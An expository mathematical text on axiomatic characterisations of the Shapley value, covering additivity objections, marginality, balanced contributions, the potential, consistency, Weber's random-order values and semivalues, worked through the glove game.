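Dubey replaced additivity because the sum of two voting games is never a voting game. In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised a different objection, which applies even where sums of games cause no technical trouble. They accepted that players' names should not matter, but doubted that a player's payoff in a combined game must equal the sum of his payoffs in the parts.

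### When the parts are played together

Luce and Raiffa doubted additivity because people may bargain differently over a combined game than over each part alone. Their example, renumbered to match the glove market, is u_12 + u_13, in which player 1 has two left gloves. Additivity gives the payoffs (1, 1/2, 1/2). In each part, players 2 and 3 have no reason to join forces, because one of them is a null player. In the combined game they still earn nothing together, but they can leave player 1 with nothing by refusing to trade. If players 2 and 3 bargain as a bloc and split the two dollars equally with player 1, the result is the Shapley value. If all three share equally, each gets 2/3. Luce and Raiffa found both divisions plausible.

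Anyone who prefers the split between blocs could take this game as support for the Shapley value, so Luce and Raiffa changed it to u_12 + u_123. Players 1 and 2 now earn a dollar together, and player 3 adds another dollar if he joins them. If the pair, as a bloc, splits this extra dollar equally with player 3, the payoffs are (3/4, 3/4, 1/2). If the three players split it equally, the payoffs are (5/6, 5/6, 1/3), which is the Shapley value. Each way of splitting therefore gives the Shapley value in only one of the two games.

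The examples show that two informal ways of bargaining conflict with additivity, but they don't supply a rule for all games. Luce and Raiffa admitted that they had no alternative and would use the Shapley value if asked to arbitrate. They thought efficiency was too strong an assumption if the value describes what players expect, but unobjectionable if it describes an arbitrator's award, where additivity is the only real difficulty. They added that, in voting, additivity would mean that power in the committees of the US Congress does not interact with power in Congress as a whole.

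The uniqueness proof applies additivity more widely than this dispute suggests, because it splits up games that nobody played in parts. The glove game, for example, becomes u_12 + u_13 − u_123. The deals u_12 and u_13 could take place separately, but no trader plays −u_123.

### The utility of holding a position

In Roth's justification, a single person compares positions in games, such as being player 1 in the glove game or player 2 in u_12, and no one bargains over a sum of games. This person ranks lotteries over positions as expected utility theory requires. Let θ_i(v) be the utility of position i in v. The scale gives utility 0 to any position in the zero game, where every coalition is worth nothing, and utility 1 to earning a dollar alone. A null player's position also has utility 0.

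Ordinary risk comes from chance moves that decide which game people play. *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences* (Ertemel, 2026) calls a person neutral to this risk if they are indifferent between position i in the averaged game pv + (1 − p)w and a lottery that gives them position i in v with probability p and position i in w otherwise. Narahari's axiom about lotteries has the same form, but Ertemel's condition describes one person's preferences.

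Additivity follows in two steps. Averaging 2v equally with the zero game gives v, so θ_i(v) = ½θ_i(2v). The game v + w is the equal average of 2v and 2w, so

θ_i(v + w) = ½θ_i(2v) + ½θ_i(2w) = θ_i(v) + θ_i(w).

A game can involve strategic risk even without chance moves. In u_T the members of T are sure of a dollar if they agree, but none knows how much he will get. A person who is neutral to this uncertainty values a place in u_T as much as a 1/|T| chance of getting the whole dollar. Additivity then extends these utilities to all games, which gives the dividend formula. Efficiency follows from this neutrality, so it is not a separate axiom.

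Other attitudes to strategic risk give other values. Suppose a cautious person values a place in a two-player unanimity game at 0.40 and a place in a three-player one at 0.25. He then values position 1 in the glove game at 0.55 and each of the other two at 0.15, which total only 0.85. A person who values a place in u_T at 1/2^(t−1), where t is the size of T, gets the Banzhaf values. Ertemel notes that Roth obtained the Banzhaf index in another 1977 paper from a different assumption about bargaining ability. Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, showed that attitudes to strategic risk also determine the utility of bargaining games without side payments.

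This defence assumes that one person makes all the comparisons and that a dollar earned alone is worth the same to him in every position. It therefore avoids Luce and Raiffa's complaint about efficiency, which concerned the separate expectations of different players. But for the same reason it doesn't predict how the players would bargain.

It doesn't remove their doubt about additivity either. Suppose a coin toss decides between 2u_12 and 2u_13. After the toss, player 1 has one partner and two dollars to divide, and a person neutral to strategic risk values the position at 1. If the players bargain before the toss, each coalition's expected worth is its worth in u_12 + u_13, and player 1 bargains with both players 2 and 3. Someone who thinks players 2 and 3 would act as a bloc and leave player 1 with 2/3 will prefer to bargain after the toss. Expected utility theory by itself permits this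 preference, but neutrality to ordinary risk rules it out. The assumption of equal chances in u_T can also be relaxed, as Ertemel does to obtain the weighted Shapley values.

### Payoffs that depend only on one's own contributions

Characterisations without additivity need another way to connect games. H. Peyton Young compared games in which a player makes the same contributions. In the glove game, player 1 adds 1 to every coalition except the empty one, and so does each of the three neighbours who can share a ladder. The neighbours save 2 in total, so efficiency and symmetry give each of them 2/3. If a player's payoff depends only on his own contributions, player 1 must also get 2/3 in the glove game, which leaves 1/6 each for the other two.

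The condition is called marginality:

φ_i(v) = φ_i(w) whenever v(S ∪ i) − v(S) = w(S ∪ i) − w(S) for every S that does not contain i.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric value that satisfies strong monotonicity. This property requires that if a player's marginal contributions in v are all at least as large as in w, his payoff in v is at least as large as in w. Young remarked at the end of the paper that the proof uses only marginality. The result appeared in a journal in 1985.

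The Shapley value satisfies marginality because the coalition formula depends only on the player's own contributions. To prove uniqueness, let φ be efficient and symmetric and satisfy marginality, and let k be the number of non-zero dividends in v. The proof is by induction on k. If k = 0, every coalition is worth zero, so all players are symmetric and each gets zero.

Now suppose that φ agrees with the Shapley value in all games with fewer than k non-zero dividends. Let R be the set of players who belong to every coalition with a non-zero dividend in v. If player i is not in R, some coalition T has a non-zero dividend and does not contain him. Let

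w = v − Δ_T·u_T.

Player i is null in u_T, so his marginal contributions are the same in v and w, and φ_i(v) = φ_i(w) by marginality. The game w has k − 1 non-zero dividends, so φ_i(w) is his Shapley value in w by the induction hypothesis. That value is also his Shapley value in v, because he has no share in Δ_T.

The players in R remain. Any coalition that contains one of them but not another has a dividend of zero, so they are symmetric, and both φ and the Shapley value pay them equally. Everyone outside R already gets his Shapley value under φ, and the payoffs add up to v(N) under both rules. The members of R therefore share the same total under both, so φ is the Shapley value.

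In the glove game, player 1 is the only member of R. To find player 2's payoff, we remove u_13, which doesn't affect his contributions, and get u_12 − u_123. In this game, players 1 and 2 earn a dollar together, but lose it if player 3 joins them. Player 3 has the same contributions as in −u_123, so he gets −1/3. The payoffs sum to zero, so players 1 and 2 get 1/3 in total, which they split equally by symmetry. Player 2 therefore gets 1/6 in both this game and the glove game.

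Young, who considered only superadditive games, avoided such cases by starting from a game in which all players are symmetric and subtracting positive multiples of unanimity games. He used induction on the number of terms subtracted. The glove game requires only one, since it equals the ladder game minus u_23. Player 1 is null in u_23.

Marginality is weaker than additivity and the null-player axiom, the two axioms it replaces. Casajus shows that it follows from them: if player i has the same marginal contributions in v and w, he is null in v − w, so his payoffs in v and w are equal. Marginality alone implies neither axiom. Paying everyone his Shapley value plus 1 satisfies marginality but not the null-player axiom, and paying each player the square of what he earns alone satisfies marginality but not additivity. Neither rule is efficient. Together with efficiency and symmetry, marginality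 implies both additivity and the null-player axiom.

Strong monotonicity is also appealing in practice when a game changes over time, as when a firm's costs fall, because a department that becomes more useful to every possible group should not get less. Young contrasted it with Nimrod Megiddo's weaker requirement that no one's payoff should fall when v(N) grows and all other worths stay the same. The nucleolus, another well-known single-valued solution, violates even Megiddo's requirement.

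Under marginality, a player's payoff doesn't depend on how his contributions compare with the other players'. Player 1 makes the same contributions in the ladder game and the glove game, so he gets the same payoff in both, even though it is a third of the total in the first and two-thirds in the second. Someone who thinks a fair share depends on what everybody contributes has a reason to reject marginality.

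The condition is also too weak for voting games alone. Suppose a rule pays each player 1/3 in the three-player glove game and in its dual, where player 1 wins alone and players 2 and 3 win together, whichever player has the special position. In all other three-player voting games, it pays the Shapley value. This rule is efficient and symmetric. It also satisfies marginality, because no player has the same contributions in a glove game or its dual as in any other voting game. The ladder game would rule it out, but it isn't a voting game.

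### Equal losses from each other's departure

Roger Myerson's condition of 1980, balanced contributions, compares a game with the smaller games that remain when someone leaves. Manuel, González-Arangüena and van den Brink (2012), in *Players Indifferent to Cooperate and Characterizations of the Shapley Value*, state it as follows. Write φ_i(N) for player i's payoff in v and φ_i(N \ j) for his payoff in the subgame without player j. For any two players,

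φ_i(N) − φ_i(N \ j) = φ_j(N) − φ_j(N \ i).

What player i loses if j leaves is equal to what j loses if i leaves.

Dividends make it easy to see that the Shapley value has this property. The dividend of a coalition depends only on the worths inside it, so when j leaves, the coalitions without him keep their dividends and those with him disappear. Player i therefore loses

Σ Δ_T/|T|, summed over all T that contain both i and j.

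Exchanging i and j leaves this sum unchanged, so j's loss is the same.

In the glove game, the sum for players 1 and 2 is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Without player 2, player 1 has only player 3 to trade with and gets 1/2 instead of 2/3. Without player 1, player 2 gets nothing instead of 1/6. For players 2 and 3, the sum is −1/3, and each gains 1/3 if the other leaves, going from 1/6 to 1/2.

Balanced contributions and efficiency determine the value without symmetry, additivity or the null-player axiom. With one player, efficiency fixes the payoff. With more, suppose that the payoffs in all smaller games are known. Rearranging the condition gives

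φ_i(N) − φ_j(N) = φ_i(N \ j) − φ_j(N \ i),

so the smaller games determine the difference between any two payoffs, and efficiency determines their sum. In the glove game, player 1 must get 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 more than player 2, and players 2 and 3 must get the same. The only payoffs with these differences and a total of 1 are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

Whether equal losses are fair depends on how one measures them. On the landlord's farm, the Shapley value is 7 for the landlord and 5/3 for each of the three peasants. If a peasant leaves, the landlord's payoff falls by 5/3 to 16/3, and if the landlord leaves, the peasant's payoff also falls by 5/3. This loss is less than a quarter of the landlord's income but all of the peasant's. The model assumes that utility is transferable at a rate of one to one, which makes equal dollar losses a natural standard, but they do not represent equal bargaining pressure.

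Manuel and colleagues show that the Shapley value is the only efficient value that satisfies two conditions. First, if two players become enemies but stay in the game, which removes the dividends of all coalitions containing both, their payoffs must change by the same amount. Second, if two players are in parts of the game that don't interact, such as players 1 and 4 in 2u_123 + u_45, and one leaves, the other's payoff must stay the same.

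If players 1 and 2 quarrel in the glove game, u_13 remains and they each lose 1/6. But if players 2 and 3 quarrel, u_12 + u_13 remains, which is worth two dollars even though the market has only one left glove and can make only one pair. This happens because the other players are assumed to be able to deal with each enemy separately and add up the proceeds. Myerson's condition avoids this problem because a player who has left cannot trade with anyone.

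### The potential

Paying each player what the group would lose without him usually gives the wrong total, as the two partners who earn 100 together found. In *Potential, Value, and Consistency* (1989), Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell kept this idea but replaced the worth of the group with another number, chosen so that the losses do add up. They called it the potential P. It is zero when there are no players, and in every game

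Σ [P(N) − P(N \ i)] = v(N), summed over all players i.

There is only one such function. Solving the equation for P(N) gives

P(N) = (1/n) · [v(N) + Σ P(N \ i)],

which determines the potential of each group from those of the groups with one player fewer. For the partners, each alone has a potential of 0, so together they have a potential of 100/2 = 50. Each of them would reduce it by 50 by leaving, and 50 is what each receives.

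In terms of dividends,

P(N) = Σ Δ_T/|T|, summed over all non-empty T ⊆ N.

When player i leaves, P loses the terms Δ_T/|T| for the coalitions T that contain him. These terms add up to his Shapley value, which is therefore his marginal contribution to P. Summing the marginal contributions over all players counts each Δ_T/|T| |T| times, once for each member of T, so the total is the sum of all dividends, v(N), as the definition of the potential requires.

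For the glove game, P = 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 with all three players. Without player 2 the game is u_13, and without player 3 it is u_12, so P is 1/2 in both cases. Without player 1, P is 0. The differences for players 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The potential also has a formula in terms of worths, which appears in *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025):

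P(N) = Σ [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] · v(S), summed over all non-empty S ⊆ N.

The weight equals 1/s divided by the number of coalitions of size s. So P is the sum, over all sizes, of the average worth per member among coalitions of that size. In the glove game these averages are 0 for single players, 1/3 for pairs and 1/3 for the full group, so P is again 2/3.

The definition treats players alike without mentioning symmetry, because every player's payoff is a difference in the same function P. It also implies balanced contributions, because player i's loss when j leaves is P(N) − P(N \ i) − P(N \ j) + P(N \ {i, j}), which stays the same when i and j are swapped.

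By itself, P is an accounting device, not an amount anyone receives. In *A Noncooperative Interpretation of Value and Potential*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that it equals the value of a contest between two outsiders. One wants to buy off all the players as cheaply as possible and chooses the order in which to approach them. The other sets the players' prices to make this as expensive as possible.

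### Consistency

Hart and Mas-Colell used the potential to derive a further property of the Shapley value, which concerns what happens after some players have collected their payoffs and gone. If the remaining players apply the same rule to what is left, their payoffs should not change. To make this exact, one has to say what each coalition of the remaining players is worth. Let T be the set of those who remain. As Hart defines it, the worth of S in the reduced game is

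v_T(S) = v(S ∪ Tᶜ) − Σ φ_i(S ∪ Tᶜ), summed over all i in Tᶜ,

where Tᶜ is the set of players who have gone. The members of S imagine working with the departed players but without the rest of T, and paying them what the rule φ gives them in that smaller game. The rule is consistent if φ_j(T, v_T) = φ_j(N, v) for every T and every j in T.

Suppose player 3 leaves the glove game with 1/6. Players 1 and 2 then have 5/6 to share. Without player 2, player 1 could have traded with player 3, paid him 1/2 and kept the other 1/2, so v_T(1) = 1/2. Without player 1, player 2 could have earned nothing with player 3, so v_T(2) = 0. Cooperation between players 1 and 2 adds 5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3. Splitting this gain equally gives player 1 a payoff of 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and player 2 a payoff of 1/6, as before.

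The potential gives a short proof that this always works. By efficiency, v_T(S) is the total payoff of the members of S in the game on S ∪ Tᶜ. Now define

Q(S) = P(S ∪ Tᶜ) − P(Tᶜ).

Q is zero for the empty coalition, and the differences Q(S) − Q(S \ i) over the members i of S add up to v_T(S). Only one function has these properties, so Q is the potential of the reduced game. Player j's payoff in that game is Q(T) − Q(T \ j) = P(N) − P(N \ j), which is his payoff in the original game.

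Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the Shapley value is the only consistent rule that splits the gains from cooperation equally in every two-player game, because these two requirements imply Myerson's balanced contributions condition. Suppose that everyone except i and j leaves. The gain in the reduced game is split equally, so the difference between their payoffs is v_T(i) − v_T(j). But v_T(i) is what remains of v(N \ j) after the players other than i have received their payoffs in the game without j, which is φ_i(N \ j). Likewise, v_T(j) is φ_j(N \ i). So φ_i(N) − φ_j(N) = φ_i(N \ j) − φ_j(N \ i), which is Myerson's condition.

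The meaning of consistency depends on how the reduced game is defined. Driessen's *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory* (1991) reviews characterisations of the core, the prekernel and the prenucleolus that also use consistency, though these solutions can differ widely from the Shapley value. For the core and the prenucleolus, the usual reduced game lets a remaining player hire the departed ones at the payoffs they received. In the glove game, player 1 could then hire player 3 for 1/6 and secure all of the remaining 5/6, so player 2 would get nothing. The Shapley value is therefore not consistent in this sense, but the core division (1, 0, 0) is.

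*Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* makes a similar comparison for games in which some players become null instead of leaving. The Shapley value satisfies one version of consistency. The rule that gives each player what he earns alone plus an equal share of the remainder satisfies another, and the rule that gives each player what the group would lose without him plus an equal share of the remainder satisfies a third. In the glove game, player 1 gets 2/3 under the first rule, 1/3 under the second and 1 under the third. Using consistency to choose between these rules therefore requires first choosing how to account for the absent players.

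*Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) extends balanced contributions and consistency to games like that of the three boats, where a coalition's worth depends on what outsiders do. Each condition leads to the MPW solution, a generalisation of the Shapley value.

### Comparing two players

Young's condition compares one player's contributions in two games. Casajus (2011), in *Differential marginality, van den Brink fairness, and the Shapley value*, compared the difference between two players instead. Suppose that v(S ∪ i) − v(S ∪ j) = w(S ∪ i) − w(S ∪ j) for every S that contains neither i nor j. Differential marginality then requires

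φ_i(v) − φ_j(v) = φ_i(w) − φ_j(w).

This, efficiency and the null-player axiom together uniquely determine the Shapley value, even if the axioms apply only to superadditive games or only to convex ones.

The glove game and u_13 illustrate the condition. In both games, players 1 and 3 together earn a dollar more than players 2 and 3 together, and neither player 1 nor player 2 earns anything alone. In u_13, player 1 gets 1/2 and player 2, who is null, gets 0. So player 1 must also get 1/2 more than player 2 in the glove game. Since players 2 and 3 are symmetric there and the payoffs sum to 1, the payoffs are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

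Casajus showed that, on large classes of games, differential marginality is equivalent to the fairness axiom René van den Brink proposed in 2001. Under this axiom, adding a game in which two players are symmetric must change both players' payoffs by the same amount. For example, adding u_12 − u_123 to u_13 gives the glove game. Players 1 and 2 are symmetric in the added game, and the Shapley value of each rises by 1/6.

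Casajus and Yokote (2017), in *Weak differential marginality and the Shapley value*, relaxed the requirement. When two players' contributions to coalitions containing neither of them change by the same amount, the two payoffs need only change in the same direction. If player 1 gains in moving from u_13 to the glove game, player 2 must gain too, though not necessarily the same 1/6. With more than two players, this weaker condition, together with efficiency and the null-player axiom, still singles out the Shapley value, even though it restricts only the direction of the changes and not their size.

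Casajus (2018), in *Symmetry, mutual dependence, and the weighted Shapley values*, weakened the condition again, so that all the weighted Shapley values with positive weights satisfy it. A 2026 paper by Casajus in *Discrete Applied Mathematics* gives related characterisations of the Shapley value and the weighted values by relaxing differential marginality.

These conditions are more closely related to additivity than they appear. *ESENSC* (2026), which proposes a way to attribute a machine-learning model's output to its inputs with less computation, notes that symmetry and additivity together imply differential marginality. *Differential marginality, inessential games and convex combinations of values* shows that the converse holds under certain conditions.

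### Whether the objection survives

Any list of axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies implies additivity, since the Shapley value is additive. Someone who rejects additivity must therefore reject at least one axiom in every such list. Luce and Raiffa's example shows which one. Suppose a rule splits the gains equally between two players, as they thought reasonable, but pays 2/3 to each player in u_12 + u_13. The rule is efficient, symmetric and pays null players nothing in these games, so it must violate the condition that takes the place of additivity:

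| Condition | What it requires in u_12 + u_13 | What happens with 2/3 each |
|---|---|---|
| Marginality | Player 2 gets 1/2, as in u_12, where his contributions are the same | He gets 2/3 |
| Balanced contributions | Players 1 and 2 lose equally by each other's departure | Player 1 loses 1/6 and player 2 loses 2/3 |
| Consistency | Players 1 and 2 still get 2/3 each after player 3 leaves with 2/3 | They get 11/12 and 5/12 |
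| Differential marginality | Player 1 gets 1/2 more than player 2, as in u_13 | They get the same |

For Luce and Raiffa, players 2 and 3 can gain by bargaining as a bloc. Marginality rules this out because player 3's arrival doesn't change what player 2 adds to any coalition, so it can't change what player 2 gets. An opponent of additivity will object to that as well, but then has to explain why a trader should earn more because someone else has made a separate deal with the same partner. That is a more definite question than whether payoffs in sums of games should add up.

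Balanced contributions and the potential also have the advantage of comparing the glove market only with markets that have fewer traders. They need neither −u_123 nor ladders. For a voting game, they need only the games that remain when some voters are absent, so they determine the payoffs where marginality does not. However, they require the rule to divide the full worth of every smaller group, although most of those groups will never form. On the landlord's farm, the argument for paying a peasant 5/3 depends on how the landlord and two peasants would share 10, which depends on how the landlord and one peasant would share 6.

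## Random-order values and Weber's theorem

The marginal vector of the order 1, 2, 3 satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except symmetry. So does a weighted average of marginal vectors if the weights on the orders are unequal enough to favour someone. These averages are called random-order values. They suit cases where players who contribute equally have unequal positions, such as when one trader lives far from the market and never arrives first. Robert Weber proved that no other values satisfy both the remaining axioms and positivity, an axiom that rules out negative payoffs in monotone games. In these games, adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. The theorem is in Weber's chapter *Probabilistic values for games* (1988), which has the same title as a 1977 discussion paper by Dubey and Weber.

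### Separate probabilities and a common order

Weber started from a wider family in which each player has his own probabilities. Let p_i(S) be the probability that player i joins the coalition S, where S does not contain him. For each player these probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. A probabilistic value pays him his expected marginal contribution:

φ_i(v) = Σ p_i(S) · [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)], summed over all S that do not contain i.

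The probabilities are the same in every game. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, interpreted them as beliefs about which coalition will eventually invite player i to join as coalitions grow by taking in members.

A random-order value starts from a single probability distribution over the n! orders, and all players use it. Then p_i(S) is the total probability of the orders in which the players before i are exactly the members of S, so every random-order value is also a probabilistic value. Suppose that player 3 is the trader who never arrives first, and that the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 and 2, 3, 1 have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The players' probabilities are then:

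| Player | Joins nobody | Joins one other player | Joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 (player 2) | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 (player 1) | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 (player 1), 0.2 (player 2) | 0.7 |

In the glove game, player 1 earns a dollar unless he arrives first, and each of the others earns a dollar only by joining when player 1 is the only one there. The payoffs are therefore (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If player 3 instead felt sure of arriving when only player 1 was there, he would expect a dollar. The three expectations would still form a probabilistic value, but they would add up to 1.9.

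By Weber's theorem, the players' separate expectations add up to v(N) in every game exactly when the probabilistic value is a random-order value. The players' probabilities must then all come from one distribution over orders. Dehez calls efficient probabilistic values "quasi-values". *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), which classifies ways of crediting a model's output to its inputs, uses the same name for random-order values.

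### From the axioms to expected contributions

Weber's theorem is that a value satisfies linearity, the null-player axiom, positivity and efficiency if and only if it is a random-order value. The "if" direction is easy, because every marginal vector has these four properties and averaging with fixed weights preserves them.

For the other direction, suppose φ satisfies the four axioms. Since φ is additive, it is linear if multiplying a game by a number c multiplies the payoffs by c. Additivity implies this for fractions, and positivity extends it to all real numbers. If v is monotone and a < c < b, where a and b are positive fractions, then (c − a)v and (b − c)v are monotone too, so φ_i(cv) lies between a·φ_i(v) and b·φ_i(v). Since a and b can be arbitrarily close to c, φ_i(cv) = c·φ_i(v). Every game is the difference of two monotone games, so by additivity the result holds for all games.

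Let e_S be the game in which S is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Any game v is the sum of the games v(S)·e_S. By linearity,

φ_i(v) = Σ a_i(S) · v(S), summed over all non-empty S,

where a_i(S) is player i's payoff in e_S. At this stage a player's payoff is just a weighted sum of worths, and the weights may have any sign.

Let S be a non-empty coalition without player i. In the game e_S + e_(S ∪ i), S is worth 1 with or without player i, and all other coalitions are worth 0. Player i is null in this game, so the null-player axiom gives a_i(S) + a_i(S ∪ i) = 0. If we write p_i(S) for a_i(S ∪ i), each pair of terms becomes p_i(S) · [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)], and the payoff is a weighted sum of marginal contributions.

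The game u_i, in which player i adds 1 to every coalition he joins, shows that his weights add up to 1. His payoff in u_i is the sum of his weights. The other players are null, so by efficiency he gets 1. Without efficiency, this step needs the dummy axiom, which gives v(i) to a player who adds exactly v(i) to every coalition he joins.

Positivity implies that each weight p_i(S) is non-negative. For a coalition S without player i, consider the game in which every coalition that contains S and at least one other player is worth 1, and all others are worth 0. Player i adds 1 when he joins S and nothing when he joins any other coalition, so his payoff is p_i(S). Since the game is monotone, positivity implies that this payoff is non-negative. The value also determines its probabilities, since each p_i(S) is a payoff in such a game.

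Linearity, positivity and the dummy axiom thus characterise the probabilistic values. Weber gave a version of this result for voting games in 1979. He could not use the game e_S + e_(S ∪ i) there, because a winning coalition in it may become a losing one when it gains members. Instead, he used the unanimity games u_T for coalitions T without player i, starting with T = N \ i and working down to smaller coalitions.

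Without positivity, the weights on orders still add up to 1, but some may be negative. For example, a weight of 2 on the order 1, 2, 3 and −1 on the order 2, 1, 3 gives a linear and efficient value that pays null players nothing. In the glove game its payoffs are (−1, 2, 0), so the owner of the only left glove loses a dollar.

### Efficiency as a flow

Adding up the payoffs of all players and collecting the terms with v(S) shows what efficiency requires. The number v(S) appears with a plus sign when a member of S is the last to join it, and with a minus sign when an outsider joins it. Its total coefficient is

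Σ p_i(S \ i) over the members i of S, minus Σ p_i(S) over the players i outside S.

The payoffs add up to v(N) in every game only if the coefficient of v(S) in their sum is 1 for S = N and 0 for every other non-empty coalition S.

We can picture each coalition as a junction and each possible arrival as a pipe, with the pipe from S to S ∪ i carrying p_i(S). Efficiency requires one unit to flow into N and inflow to equal outflow at every coalition between ∅ and N, so one unit must leave ∅. In the example with the distant trader, 0.5 flows from ∅ to {1} and 0.5 to {2}. The coalition {1, 2} receives 0.4 from {1} and 0.3 from {2}, and passes on 0.7 to the full group.

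Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, express the balance with a matrix that has a row for each player and a column for each coalition. The value is efficient exactly when the column for ∅ sums to −1, the column for N sums to 1, and every other column sums to 0. *Flow methods for cooperative games with generalized coalition configuration* (2024) extends the argument to a wider class of games, in which a value based on marginal contributions is efficient if and only if it comes from such a flow.

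The remaining task is to find an order distribution that produces the flow. Let f(S) be the total amount that leaves S. Start with nobody present. Whenever the players present are S, let player i arrive next with probability

p_i(S) / f(S).

These probabilities add up to 1 because their numerators sum to f(S). By induction on the size of S, the process reaches each coalition S with probability f(S). This is true of ∅, where f is 1. If it is true of all coalitions with one player fewer than S, the process reaches S by way of S \ i with probability f(S \ i) · p_i(S \ i)/f(S \ i) = p_i(S \ i). Adding these over the members i of S gives the total flow into S, which equals f(S) by the balance condition. The process never reaches a coalition with no flow, so it never divides by zero.

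Player i therefore joins exactly S with probability f(S) · p_i(S)/f(S) = p_i(S), so his expected contribution over the random order is his payoff under φ, which completes the proof. In the example, player 1 arrives first with probability 0.5 and player 2 follows him with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the order 1, 2, 3 has probability 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4.

The next arrival depends only on which players are present, not on the order in which they arrived, so the process is a Markov chain. Faigle and Grabisch study a general class of such chains, in which players may also leave. The class includes one they call the Shapley–Weber process.

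### One value, several order distributions

With three players, the value determines the probability distribution over orders. The order 1, 2, 3 is the only one in which player 2 arrives when just player 1 is present, so its probability is p_2({1}). The same argument gives the probabilities of the other five orders.

With four players, different distributions over orders can give the same payoffs in every game. One distribution puts probability ½ on each of the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3. Another puts ½ on each of 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 3, 4. In both, players 1 and 2 arrive first and second, each with an even chance of being first, and players 3 and 4 each have an even chance of being third. The amounts in all the pipes are therefore equal, and so are the payoffs in every game. Under the first distribution player 3 comes third exactly when player 1 comes first, and under the second exactly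 when player 2 does, but no marginal contribution depends on this correlation. For this flow, the construction with conditional probabilities produces a third distribution, with ¼ on each of the four orders.

Different distributions over arrival orders can produce the same flow whenever the flow can enter and leave some coalition in at least two ways, which requires two players inside the coalition and two outside. With four players, a distribution over orders has 23 free numbers and a flow has 17, while with ten players the distribution has 3,628,799 and the flow has 4,097. Arrival order is therefore a convenient way to describe a random-order value, but the payoffs are evidence only about how likely each player is to join each coalition.

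Derks (2005) proved the theorem differently in *A new proof for Weber's characterization of the random order values*. He used a combinatorial result that Vasil'ev (2003) had discussed in *Extreme points of the Weber polytope*, and also gave a new and intuitive proof of that result. An extreme point of a set is one that is not a mixture of other points in the set. The extreme points of the set of balanced flows are the flows that send the whole unit along a single order, and every balanced flow is a mixture of them.

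Splitting the flow into paths produces such a mixture. Start at ∅ and repeatedly follow any pipe with positive flow. The balance condition guarantees a way out of every coalition reached before N, so the path ends at N and describes an order. Give this order a probability equal to the smallest flow on the path, subtract that amount from every pipe along it, and repeat. The remaining flow is still balanced, and each round empties at least one pipe, so with ten players the procedure ends after at most 5,120 rounds. Different choices of path give the different distributions in the four-player example. Choosing 1, 2, 3, 4 first leaves only 2, 1, 4, 3, while choosing 1, 2, 4, 3 first leaves only 2, 1, 3, 4.

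Clark and Montgomery-Smith also use extreme points in their proof. They apply the Krein–Milman theorem, by which a compact convex set consists of the mixtures of its extreme points and the limits of such mixtures. They replace the null-player axiom and positivity with one condition, "reasonableness", which requires that in a monotone game nobody gets less than his smallest marginal contribution or more than his largest. The linear, efficient and reasonable values are again the random-order values. This version is probably more persuasive to someone who doubts positivity as a separate axiom.

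### Adding symmetry

Symmetry makes the flow split evenly. In the game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains S and at least one other player, all players outside S are symmetric. Their payoffs are the amounts that leave S through their pipes, so these amounts are equal. At every stage, each player who has not yet arrived is therefore equally likely to come next. The probability of any order is then

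1/n · 1/(n − 1) · … · 1 = 1/n!,

and the value is the Shapley value. Positivity is not needed here. The flow out of ∅ is 1 and splits into equal parts, which determines the flow into every single player, then the flow into every pair, and so on up to N. The amounts turn out to be positive without any axiom to that effect.

### Semivalues: symmetry without efficiency

A player assessing only his own prospects does not need a value to be efficient. Dubey, Neyman and Weber's *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1979; journal version 1981) therefore drops efficiency and keeps linearity, symmetry, positivity and the dummy axiom. The values that satisfy these four axioms are called semivalues. For a fixed set of players, a semivalue is a probabilistic value in which p_i(S) depends only on the size of S.

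Dubey and colleagues wanted values that apply to groups of every size at once, so that adding null players changes nothing. Let m_t be the payoff of each member of T in the unanimity game u_T, where T has t members. With three players, the probabilities of joining a given coalition of no, one or two players are

1 − 2m_2 + m_3, m_2 − m_3, and m_3.

None of them may be negative, and larger groups add similar conditions on m_4, m_5 and so on. By a classical theorem about moments, the sequences that meet all these conditions are those of the form

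m_t = the average of x^(t−1),

where x is a random number between 0 and 1 with some fixed distribution, and each sequence comes from exactly one distribution.

Some rules that work for three players fail this test. Suppose each player always joins exactly one of the other two, each with probability ½. Then m_2 = ½ and m_3 = 0, but no random number has an average of ½ and an average square of 0. No semivalue for four players reduces to this rule when one of them is null.

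The distribution is that of the player's own arrival time, x. When the Shapley value is defined with random arrival times, x is uniform between 0 and 1. For other semivalues, x follows a different distribution, while the other players' times stay uniform. If x is always ½, m_t is 1/2^(t−1) and the result is the Banzhaf value. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) lists two other families: the weighted Banzhaf values, where x is some other fixed number, and the Beta Shapley values, where x follows a beta distribution.

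The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. Efficiency in u_T requires t·m_t = 1, so m_t = 1/t for every t, and only the uniform distribution has these averages.

### The Banzhaf value and its total

The Banzhaf payoffs in the glove game, (¾, ¼, ¼), add up to 5/4. *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (2026) uses the payoffs in unanimity games to calculate Banzhaf values from dividends. For the glove game, this method gives player 1 a payoff of ½ + ½ − ¼ = ¾ and each of the others ½ − ¼ = ¼.

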